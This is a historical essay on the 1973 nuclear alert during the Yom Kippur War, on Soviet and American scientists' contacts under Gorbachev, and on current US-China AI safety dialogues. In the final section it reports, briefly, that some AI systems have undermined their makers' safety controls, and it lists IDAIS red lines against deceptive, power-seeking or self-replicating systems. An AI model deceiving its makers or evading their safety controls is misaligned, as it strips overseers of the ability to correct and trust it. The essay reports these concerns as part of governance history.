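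| 26 October, from about 9 p.m. | Brezhnev to Nixon: Israel must let supplies reach the Third Army | hotline |
| 27 October, 2:18 a.m. | Nixon: Washington will raise this urgently | hotline |

Brezhnev reminded Nixon in the first hotline message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, that they had pledged "jointly as guarantor-countries" to see the resolution carried out. He added pointedly that the reason for Israel's "treachery" was "more obvious to you". The White House sent an evasive reply in 34 minutes. Nixon wrote that he understood the Egyptians were responsible, though Kissinger, who probably drafted the reply, knew that the Israelis were on the offensive.

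That afternoon the Security Council passed a second resolution asking both sides to return to their earlier positions. The fighting continued, and on 24 October Sadat publicly asked for American and Soviet troops or observers. When Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would support a resolution to send troops, Kissinger urged against it and said, "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one."

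### The letter of 24 October

About three hours later Dobrynin telephoned with the letter. Brezhnev wrote in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* that Israel was still seizing Egyptian territory. He proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If the Americans would not act jointly, he wrote, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He asked for an immediate and clear reply.

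Read literally, Brezhnev promised only to consider some unspecified action. But he had proposed sending troops together and then warned about acting alone, which naturally suggested that he might send his own. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the letter was one of the most serious challenges ever made by a Soviet leader to an American president. He even objected to its opening, a bare "Mr. President". Yet Kissinger had begun his own message to Brezhnev the day before with a bare "Mr. Secretary General", and Burr thinks Brezhnev was copying him.

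At 10:20 p.m. Kissinger discussed the letter with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. Nixon had just fired the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and Congress had begun impeachment proceedings. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said of the Soviets.

American officials had other reasons to worry. The Soviet airlift to Egypt had stopped, which could mean that Moscow needed the aircraft for troops. Reports came in during the night that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes in Budapest were preparing to fly to Egypt. According to declassified CIA briefings reported by the Jewish news agency JTA, analysts believed a Soviet ship was taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. Kissinger said in November that nobody had confirmed this. The officials' alarm was reasonable, but they had already decided that a letter was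 a threat, and this affected how they interpreted each piece of evidence.

### Who ordered the alert

Kissinger called a meeting of the small crisis committee of senior defence, intelligence and White House officials. At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered American forces to DEFCON 3. The DEFCON ("defence condition") scale runs from 5, the normal state, to 1, and level 3 was the highest in peacetime. The committee later alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean. The National Security Archive attributes the decision on the alert to Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger.

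Nixon claimed a larger part in the alert than the documents support. He told reporters two days later that he had ordered it shortly after midnight, and wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to hold the meeting and had seen the need for "the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) also describes him receiving the letter that night. But Burr finds that Nixon did not see it until the next day and took no part in the discussions. Radchenko (2018) writes in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* that Nixon had been drinking heavily that week and that Kissinger and Haig decided not to wake him. Nixon may have given Haig some general approval in private, but Moorer's order went out before midnight, so an order from Nixon after midnight could only have confirmed it.

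The committee also wrote the reply to Brezhnev and signed it with Nixon's name, without showing it to Nixon. In the reply, the committee rejected a joint troop deployment, warned of "incalculable consequences" if Moscow acted alone, and suggested that each country could contribute some unarmed observers. Meanwhile, in a message sent at 11:55 p.m., the White House tried to persuade Sadat to withdraw his request for Soviet troops.

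Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned Dobrynin almost every hour for most of the night to ask that Moscow do nothing until the reply arrived. They never mentioned the alert, and it was not in the reply either. Embassy staff heard about it on the radio.

When Haig telephoned on 26 October to apologise for the tone of Nixon's press conference, Dobrynin complained about this silence. In the American transcript, the National Security Archive's *TELCON General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin*, he says the easiest thing would have been to call him and explain how strongly the president felt, so that Brezhnev could answer. *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, the version Dobrynin sent to Moscow, is harsher. In it, he says he also told Haig that the White House could have used the hotline, which existed for "such critical situations", and accused Washington of covering up Israeli aggression.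 Both versions contain the main complaint, but neither of these remarks is in the transcript, so he probably sharpened his words for his superiors.

The Americans had some reason to keep quiet, because advance warning would have given Moscow time to argue or move first. They could still have asked Dobrynin what "appropriate steps" meant. The following morning, an intercepted Soviet message seemed to show that troops were on their way to Cairo. Quandt, who was on the National Security Council staff, recalls that Kissinger immediately contacted Dobrynin, whom he knew well, and that Dobrynin cleared up the mistake by explaining that they were a small group of observers.

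### What Moscow meant

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo discussions during the war, later described the letter as an overreaction to Sadat's appeals and to a gloomy view of the Egyptian army's position. By his account, Brezhnev himself added the sentence about unilateral steps to frighten the Americans into restraining Israel. Israelyan said that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops or expected a military response, and he acknowledged that this forecast was wrong.

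The two governments also had different information. Washington had reports that the front was quiet by the end of 24 October, while slow Soviet communications left Brezhnev believing that Israeli attacks were continuing. On 29 October, Andropov described the daily routine to Brezhnev in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*. In the morning Washington would send assurances that the ceasefire was nearly settled. In the afternoon Sadat would summon the Soviet ambassador, say the situation was catastrophic and demand help at once. Andropov called this "a kind of sabotage" and thought the Americans and Arabs were wearing Brezhnev out.

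The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Leonid Brezhnev's Daily Schedule, 20-29 October 1973* gives some support to the view that Brezhnev was exhausted. He was telephoning Cairo at four in the morning on 21 October. He left Moscow for his hunting lodge the next day, and the schedule lists no Politburo meeting led by him until the 25th. Radchenko thinks Brezhnev wrote the letter at the lodge while sleeping pills and alcohol were affecting his judgement. Brezhnev also asked the Politburo to consider sending warships to Tel Aviv or allowing Egypt to fire Soviet rockets deep into Israel, but his colleagues quietly blocked these ideas. Andropov's letter mentions only overwork, so it does not confirm the account of pills and alcohol.

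Israelyan's account is not neutral, since a retired diplomat might prefer to remember the threat to intervene as a bluff. Radchenko's evidence also makes that account less reassuring, because a leader who was considering rocket attacks might have wanted to send troops too. But both accounts suggest that the Soviet government as a whole had no plan to intervene.

Brezhnev's friendship with Nixon and Kissinger may have made the misunderstanding worse. He wrote in the letter that he highly valued their "understanding" to act jointly, and Radchenko (2024), in *Yom Kippur*, describes the war as a test of his hope of managing world affairs with Washington. Brezhnev saw a joint force as a way to carry out what he and Kissinger had agreed in Moscow, while Kissinger saw it as a way for the Soviets to get troops into Egypt. The two had talked for hours without settling what a joint guarantee meant,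 partly because Kissinger had deliberately avoided doing so.

Three days later Washington was still misquoting the disputed sentence. In his reply, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon quoted Brezhnev as asking the Americans to act "promptly", but Brezhnev had written "jointly". Nixon told him that "these are serious words and were taken seriously here".

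### Whether the alert deterred anything

The case for the alert rests mainly on what Brezhnev did next. The American reply reached the Soviet embassy at 12:40 p.m. Moscow time, just before the Politburo met, and American radio was already reporting the alert. That afternoon, Washington time, Brezhnev answered that he had sent 70 people to observe the ceasefire and was ready to cooperate with American observers. His message, as given in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, does not mention the alert or sending troops. Kissinger was plainly relieved and admitted that he had not been completely sure Brezhnev would respond this way.

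Brezhnev had even passed up a chance to protest. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin had advised Moscow to criticise the alert publicly and demand an explanation under the two countries' agreement on preventing nuclear war. He worried that the Soviet Union would otherwise seem to have given in. The alert may have frightened Brezhnev into caution, but it is equally possible that he had never planned to intervene and saw no reason to prolong the quarrel once the Americans had offered to send observers.

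Kissinger's explanation changed over time. On 25 October he told a Chinese diplomat that Brezhnev had been bluffing. Years later he said that he had not thought so at the time, but that he could not have taken the risk either way. Quandt thought it was a bluff, and recalled that "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Schlesinger offered a good reading of the letter, though about twelve hours late, at a meeting on the morning after the alert. He suggested that the Soviets might be genuinely worried about the Third Army and might suspect the Americans of encouraging Israel.

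The alert probably did not stop an invasion, because there is little sign that one was coming. Radchenko, who blames the crisis on bad management in Moscow, thinks the alert sobered Brezhnev, and it may also have helped colleagues who were already trying to restrain him. A firm private reply, together with pressure on Israel, would very likely have achieved the same with less danger. Dobrynin claimed that in early November Kissinger privately expressed regret for a "rash move". Quandt thinks the episode helped end any effective policy of détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, for the rest of Kissinger's time in office.

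On the evening of 26 October, Brezhnev used the hotline to ask Nixon to make Israel let food and medical supplies through to the Third Army, and said the alert would not intimidate him. Kissinger, who was already pressing Dinitz about the supplies, sent him a copy of the message and told him that Israel had until eight the next morning to agree. At 6:20 a.m., Israel accepted an Egyptian proposal for direct talks and a supply convoy. The hotline message gave Kissinger useful evidence to show Israel, but he would probably have insisted anyway, since he considered the destruction of the Third Army unacceptable.

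### What had changed since 1967

Kosygin's threat in June 1967 was more explicit than Brezhnev's in October 1973, yet Johnson answered it calmly in about half an hour. The United States took more than seven and a half hours to answer Brezhnev, and had alerted its nuclear forces long before it replied.

The route explains little of this. In 1967 the threat and the answer both went by hotline, whereas in 1973 the most dangerous exchange went through the Soviet embassy and the hotline carried only the protests and the messages about the Third Army's supplies. The embassy dictated Brezhnev's letter by telephone, which was quick, while the hotline message of 26 October began to arrive shortly after nine and did not reach the White House Situation Room until 11:35. If the letter had come by hotline, the same officials would have read it without Nixon and very probably have reached the same decision.

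Circumstances in Washington and the Middle East mattered more. In 1967, Johnson had made the decisions himself, and Israel had nearly finished fighting. In 1973, Nixon was in no condition to decide, and Kissinger and his colleagues believed Moscow was exploiting this. Soviet intervention also looked easier to carry out because the Soviet fleet was larger and a Soviet airlift had been running for two weeks.

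American and Soviet leaders had much more prior contact in 1973 than in 1967, when Johnson answered a threat from Kosygin, whom he had never met. By October 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev had held two summits, and Kissinger and Dobrynin had talked about the Middle East as recently as that March, according to the Office of the Historian. The National Security Archive's *TELECON Amb. Dobrynin/Secretary Kissinger* records Kissinger reminding Dobrynin on 13 October that "you and I have handled crises before".

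## Scientists' contacts and the opening under Gorbachev, 1983 to 1989

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, reopened the argument over missile defence. A group of Soviet scientists wrote asking whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about such systems. Four Americans whose views had not changed went to Moscow that November, when relations were so bad that many scientists were boycotting contacts. Within two years some of their hosts were advising a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

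### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had founded the group, the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, that spring. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and one of the four visitors, chaired the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a small organisation started by veterans of the atomic bomb project. According to him, only the FAS answered the committee's letter directly. The FAS accepted the invitation even though it had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb whom the government had exiled to Gorky for his dissent.

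Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion programme and was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, the two posts from which Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had supported limits on missile defence in the 1960s. His deputies included Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst. Von Hippel told Spencer, in *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, that he at first took Kokoshin for a minder sent to keep naive scientists out of trouble.

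The Americans hoped the committee had influence but did not know whether it did. "We weren't into Kremlinology and we had never heard of Gorbachev," von Hippel says in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). They did not learn that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev until after he took power in March 1985.

Velikhov owed this access to his Soviet career rather than to his American friends. He and Gorbachev had known each other since their student days at Moscow State University, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). He advised the party leadership on advanced weapons, and around 1980 he joined a review that rejected a Soviet plan for interceptors in orbit. He also accompanied Gorbachev to London in 1984.

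The American contacts gave Velikhov ideas to take to his leaders, and they had one result before Gorbachev took power. In early 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the American physicist Richard Garwin. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that his country would stop testing them. Two weeks later a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Velikhov's hopes for further progress under Andropov ended.

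### An agreement in six days

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and officials hinted that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could check. Velikhov later told Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that he had already discussed the idea with Gorbachev and had his agreement, though not formal permission.

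Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, independently had a similar idea. He was trying to count secret American tests and thought of placing seismic stations around the test site in Nevada. He expected funders to reject this as one-sided, so a colleague suggested covering the Soviet Union as well. In *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he recalls showing draft letters to Reagan and Gorbachev to a Soviet diplomat in Washington. The diplomat insisted that the letters also ask the United States to stop testing, which ruined the plan.

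Cochran then asked the FAS how to talk to Soviet scientists. It invited him to a meeting with an academy delegation in Virginia in March 1986, where the response was much warmer. The next month von Hippel was in Moscow with a group of parliamentarians, who had a stiff, polite conversation with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Von Hippel then took them to see Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. The two physicists agreed to hold a workshop in May.

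Three groups brought proposals to the workshop. The parliamentarians could proceed only if the United States joined the moratorium, and a seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed his government's support, but the NRDC could proceed without either. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987) gives most of the dates below.

| 1986 | Step |
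|---|---|
| 22 May | Cochran presents the NRDC's proposal in Moscow |
| 28 May | Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, sign an agreement |
| June | the NRDC raises about $1 million in three weeks |
| 4 July | American seismologists arrive in Moscow |
| 9 July | the joint team sets up the first station |
| end of August | three stations are in place, each about 200 km from the test site |

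American instruments therefore reached Kazakhstan six weeks after the signing. The losing groups' earlier work also helped, because the project used a scientific director whom the parliamentarians had recruited and a monitoring network design by Jack Evernden, the Geological Survey seismologist.

Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo had objected to letting foreigners in, and that when Gorbachev afterwards wondered whether to stop the project, he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The version he gave Spencer was less dramatic: Gorbachev left the matter open and Velikhov carried on.

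The documents make Velikhov's haste look less like a trick. When the seismologists reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, they did not yet have permission to travel to Kazakhstan. Cochran signed a memorandum saying that the research did not require them to record nuclear tests, which removed the main military objection. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the stations on 9 July, the day the first one went up. It accepted a memo that Shevardnadze and five other officials had written on 25 June, before the Americans arrived. Velikhov's haste probably made refusal more awkward, but senior officials had time to refuse.

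### What the instruments measured

Since the 1950s the American objection to a complete test ban had been that a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake or masked by one. Differences in frequency help to separate the two. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from a seismic array in Norway, made in 1979 during a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake's signal was strong between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz but much weaker between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, where the signal of a 500-ton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 km from Norway, stood out clearly (von Hippel 2013).

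Stations inside the country can do better because they also pick up frequencies of 30 or 40 hertz that fade over long distances. The teams in Kazakhstan began with portable surface instruments and later put others in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from wind and other surface noise. They recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicts that the borehole instruments would detect explosions of a few tons at the test site.

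Evernden and two colleagues had calculated that 40 high-frequency seismic stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, would be enough to verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosions. In 1960 Hans Bethe had estimated that detecting much larger tests would take 600 stations in the Soviet Union. The new calculation relied on assumptions about how quiet the ground was and how well high frequencies travelled through it, and Cochran reported that the first data from Kazakhstan agreed with them.

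The stations also helped with a dispute over the size of Soviet tests. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty both countries signed in 1974. But the rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of equal size. A wave loses the same strength in either direction between the two sites, so American scientists could measure a Nevada test of known size from Kazakhstan and work out the correction for Soviet tests. Early results were consistent with Soviet compliance, though other research had already weakened the accusation.

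However, when Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987, the Soviet government would not let the stations record its explosions. Before each test a military official flew to every station to switch it off and seal it, and that spring the stations were down about half the time. No government would accept a treaty whose monitoring stations the other side could turn off, and three stations near one test site cannot monitor a whole country. The project supported the seismologists' calculations and showed that Moscow would admit foreign inspectors, but it was not a working verification system.

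### Effects in Washington and Moscow

On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram, and the House voted the same day to stop funding all but the smallest American nuclear tests in 1987. Congress dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October.

The Defense Department disliked the project. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide there, later explained that officials had made verification their main public objection to a test ban because it was a "showstopper", and the NRDC was trying to take that objection away. The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the matching stations in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a measuring method it preferred.

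The project failed in its immediate aim, since the United States never joined Gorbachev's moratorium. Von Hippel credits it with starting the pressure in Congress that ended American testing in 1992. It may have helped, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was not testing, and these were much stronger reasons to stop.

Before Cochran reached Moscow, Gorbachev had already stopped testing and declared that verification would be no obstacle. Soon after the stations won approval, the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, as the Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted at the time. So Gorbachev would have offered inspection without the scientists, and some official arrangement would probably have followed. But in 1986 no part of the American government was willing to monitor the moratorium, so his only possible American partner was a private group. He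 found one because Velikhov and von Hippel already knew each other. Without them, American instruments would almost certainly have reached Kazakhstan later.

The resolution of 9 July supports the sceptical view that Gorbachev wanted publicity. It ordered the party's propaganda department to promote the stations with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had reasons "other than just scientific", but thought the experiments were worth doing. He was right on both points, and the stations made good propaganda because the Soviets had in fact let the Americans in.

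### Dropping the condition on missile defence

At the Reykjavik summit, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev would agree to the first cuts only if Reagan kept SDI within the limits of the ABM Treaty for ten years. Reagan refused. Four months later the Soviet leadership dropped this condition for medium-range missiles, which made a treaty possible.

The Soviet scientists had already argued that SDI was not very dangerous. A 1984 committee report recommended an "asymmetric response" to any American defences in space. Cheap countermeasures could defeat them, so the Soviet Union did not need to copy the programme. When the committee published its reasoning in 1986, angry citizens demanded that the authors be prosecuted for revealing how their country would defeat SDI. Von Hippel thought the committee's direct effect on the American debate was "negligible",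 but Gorbachev adopted the asymmetric response, and his government closed most of its comparable projects.

Gorbachev allowed Sakharov back to Moscow in December 1986. At a scientists' forum that Velikhov organised the following February, Sakharov argued publicly that there was little point in giving up an arms agreement in order to stop SDI, because the defence would be cheap to defeat. He predicted that SDI would collapse under its own weight and urged Moscow to accept deep cuts regardless. Several Soviet strategists attacked him for it. Von Hippel then presented the forum's conclusions, including Sakharov's, to Gorbachev.

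On 26 February, the Politburo decided to separate medium-range missiles from the rest of the package. Gorbachev wrote in his book *Perestroika* that he had discussed the forum with his colleagues before they made this compromise (quoted in von Hippel, 2017, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*). This is unusually direct evidence of the forum's influence, but he had good reason to flatter his foreign guests. The day before the Politburo met, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had also sent him a long memo that the National Security Archive (2019) calls the most powerful single argument for "untying the package". In it, Yakovlev analysed a visit that month by Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans, so unofficial visitors contributed to his advice too, though they were mostly politicians and former officials.

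The scientists' influence is also harder to determine than their admirers suggest. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues write that Velikhov and Sagdeev had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private. But Velikhov told Spencer that he had not promoted the idea of simply ignoring SDI. He recalled that senior officials believed the Americans would build the system whatever happened, and that he had not been "strong enough" to counteract them.

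Gorbachev would probably have dropped the condition within a year anyway. Reagan was not going to give way, Congress was restricting SDI, and by Velikhov's account Gorbachev had at first favoured treating medium-range missiles separately. The scientists made the concession easier to defend, because he could tell his generals that they would lose little by it. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated 2,611 land-based missiles. But the Politburo had not gone as far as Sakharov wanted, and the two countries did not agree on long-range weapons until 1991.

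### A thousand tanks or five thousand

Von Hippel knew at the time that Soviet reformers were using him. In the car on the way to von Hippel's speech to Gorbachev, Kokoshin made sure the speech mentioned "non-offensive defence", the idea of reorganising armies so they could stop an invasion but not launch one. West European analysts had developed the idea in Pugwash workshops, and Kokoshin had become its leading advocate in Moscow. He later urged von Hippel and three of the Europeans to write to Gorbachev about it. Gorbachev answered that their proposals were very close to his own thinking.

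In September 1988 an American group including von Hippel proposed that the Soviet Union withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe as a first step. Three months later Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000. The visitors had plainly not persuaded him to do it, but they may have been useful to Kokoshin, who could say that respected Westerners agreed with him. The Pugwash workshops had also given Kokoshin a developed plan to argue for.

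### The warhead on the *Slava*

By 1989, negotiations on long-range weapons had stalled partly over nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships. Moscow wanted to limit them. Washington replied that nobody could verify a limit, since a nuclear cruise missile looks like a conventional one. The US Navy also did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships.

The Soviet scientists first had to correct a claim made by their own side. Velikhov had believed a colleague who said an instrument could detect warheads from kilometres away, and he passed the claim on to Gorbachev. In December 1987 Gorbachev announced that his country could identify nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Two months later the Committee of Soviet Scientists brought a paper to a workshop with the Americans that found no technical basis for this. On a flight back from Nevada, Cochran then suggested to Velikhov that they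 test detectors on a real warhead. Velikhov got Gorbachev's permission over the objections of Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb.

On 5 July 1989 an American team boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta in the Black Sea and placed a gamma-ray detector on a launcher containing one nuclear cruise missile. The rays had to pass through about eight centimetres of steel, but ten minutes of measurement gave clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials that fuel a nuclear explosion. A Soviet team flew a neutron detector past the ship in a helicopter and detected the plutonium from as far as 70 metres. Another Soviet team tried to detect gamma rays from a passing vessel and failed.

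This was an easy test, since the launcher stood in the open above the deck with no shielding. Velikhov maintained that the method was realistic because hiding warheads on existing ships would cost billions of dollars. Cochran, who had organised the American side, says he knew that the method could not verify a limit and wanted the chance to experiment. The results support Cochran's view, because detecting a warhead in a known position is far from proving that a fleet has none hidden, and 70 metres is a very short distance at sea.

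The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons contained no verified limit on these missiles. The two countries made a separate political promise to keep no more than 880 each. Gorbachev already wanted a limit before the experiment, and the Americans agreed only to one that required no detectors, so the experiment probably changed little in the negotiations.

After Yalta, Velikhov took the Americans to Sary Shagan, a site in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon claimed that lasers could attack satellites. In February 1987 he had asked to open the site, but the Central Committee had refused. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that Central Committee staff worried visitors would see how old the equipment was. The Americans found lasers comparable to ordinary industrial ones. When they showed pictures to American weapons experts, one exclaimed, "Toys!" According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser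 Facility Seen As No Threat*, the Pentagon still would not withdraw its claim, because the Soviets had refused to discuss or open their laser research elsewhere.

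## Dialogues between AI scientists and the contacts they have built

On 31 October 2023, the day before the first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They feared that people would use advanced AI systems to cause great harm, or that humans would lose control of them. This was the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had held five meetings by April 2026. American and Chinese specialists had been meeting since 2019 to discuss AI and national security.

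Several dozen experts have come to know one another through these dialogues. The participants have better access to officials in Beijing than in Washington. There is little evidence so far that they have changed what either government does.

### Five meetings and five statements

The four founders of IDAIS are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk set up, organises the meetings. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies' laboratories. This protects it from the kind of suspicion that Cyrus Eaton's money brought on the early Pugwash conferences.

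| Meeting | Main worry | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | uncontrolled development of advanced AI | global coordination and much more safety research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | catastrophic misuse and loss of control | "red lines" that developers must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | how to enforce the red lines | an international body, emergency plans, proof of safety |
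| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | compulsory testing, red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | cyberattacks and biological attacks by small groups | protection of infrastructure, tests before release |

At Oxford the scientists asked mainly for coordination and money. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), they wanted leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing they were more specific, proposing a ban on developing systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction.

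In Venice they discussed how to enforce these prohibitions, according to the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Gardels gives their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Experts would set "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to do harm. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The scientists also asked for incident reporting, contingency plans, and research into ways for one state to check another's claims without learning its secrets. Soviet and American scientists had faced much the same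 verification problem when they proposed the black boxes in 1962.

By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists could point to existing AI systems that had undermined their makers' safety controls. In their London statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they turned to a more immediate danger, predicting that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds for testing a model and delaying its release. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models, so that the defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. On biology, they asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and for research on removing dangerous data before training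 models that anyone can download.

The London requests are easier for rival governments to accept than the earlier ones. A government has to believe that AI might one day escape control to support the Beijing red lines, but it can support the London measures just because it does not want criminals to shut down its hospitals. Loss of control became a brief warning about what might come later, partly because cyberattacks had become more urgent. A government that learns to test models for hacking ability could also use the same staff to test for other dangers.

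### Who kept coming back

IDAIS lists 47 people who signed at least one of its statements. Its page is most complete for the first three meetings. By a count of the signatories from those meetings, 20 people signed at least two of the three statements and nine signed all three. Three of the nine were organisers. The others were Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao and Russell attended all five meetings. So IDAIS has a stable core of about six scientists and scholars, plus a wider group that changes with the location and subject.

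AI companies are unevenly represented among the signatories. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the Beijing statement, as did the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who signed in Venice, is the only signatory from a leading American AI company. If an American model caused an emergency, the group's Chinese members might know whom to call at a university, but would be less likely to know the people running the model.

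### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a quieter dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). The two teams usually met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation (*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, 2024). Berggruen also co-hosted the Venice meeting of IDAIS, so these dialogues depend on a small group of donors.

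Participants described their methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, considered those memos the most useful. If each country thinks the other does not understand how military AI can go wrong, each may expect the other to deploy unsafe systems, and then cut corners on safety itself to keep up. A memo can show that the other country's experts understand the dangers, but not that its armed forces will listen to them.

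The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and she deliberately left it unclear whether the weapon was American or Chinese. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The games were closer to crisis preparation than anything in the IDAIS statements, because the players had to interpret an ambiguous event together. But Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military.

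In August 2024 the two teams published a joint glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting of Tsinghua thought it was mainly useful for showing why the two countries defined some terms, such as "meaningful human control", differently. In an emergency, officials could waste hours if they first discovered such a difference while trying to agree on what had happened.

### Other talks and how to choose their subjects

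Some dialogues are more open about who takes part. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates to the eighth round of another series, held in Beijing in October 2025. They included former officials, academics and people from industry, and their agenda included semiconductors. Singapore has twice brought together scientists from many countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. At the second meeting, in May 2026, the scientists updated their list to reflect growing misuse and the spread of AI agents, which act with little supervision (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)).

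*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to find good subjects for talks between the two countries. It finds strong agreement that AI should be reliable, that users should know enough about it, and that it can improve safety. Agreement is moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and weak on privacy, liability and what developers should disclose.

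Two governments can easily seem to agree about a risk while looking for different things. Chinese and American experts both worry about AI and dangerous chemicals. One Chinese state-linked institute's tests treated such chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials wanted to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing forbidden questions and still give a skilled user a great deal of help.

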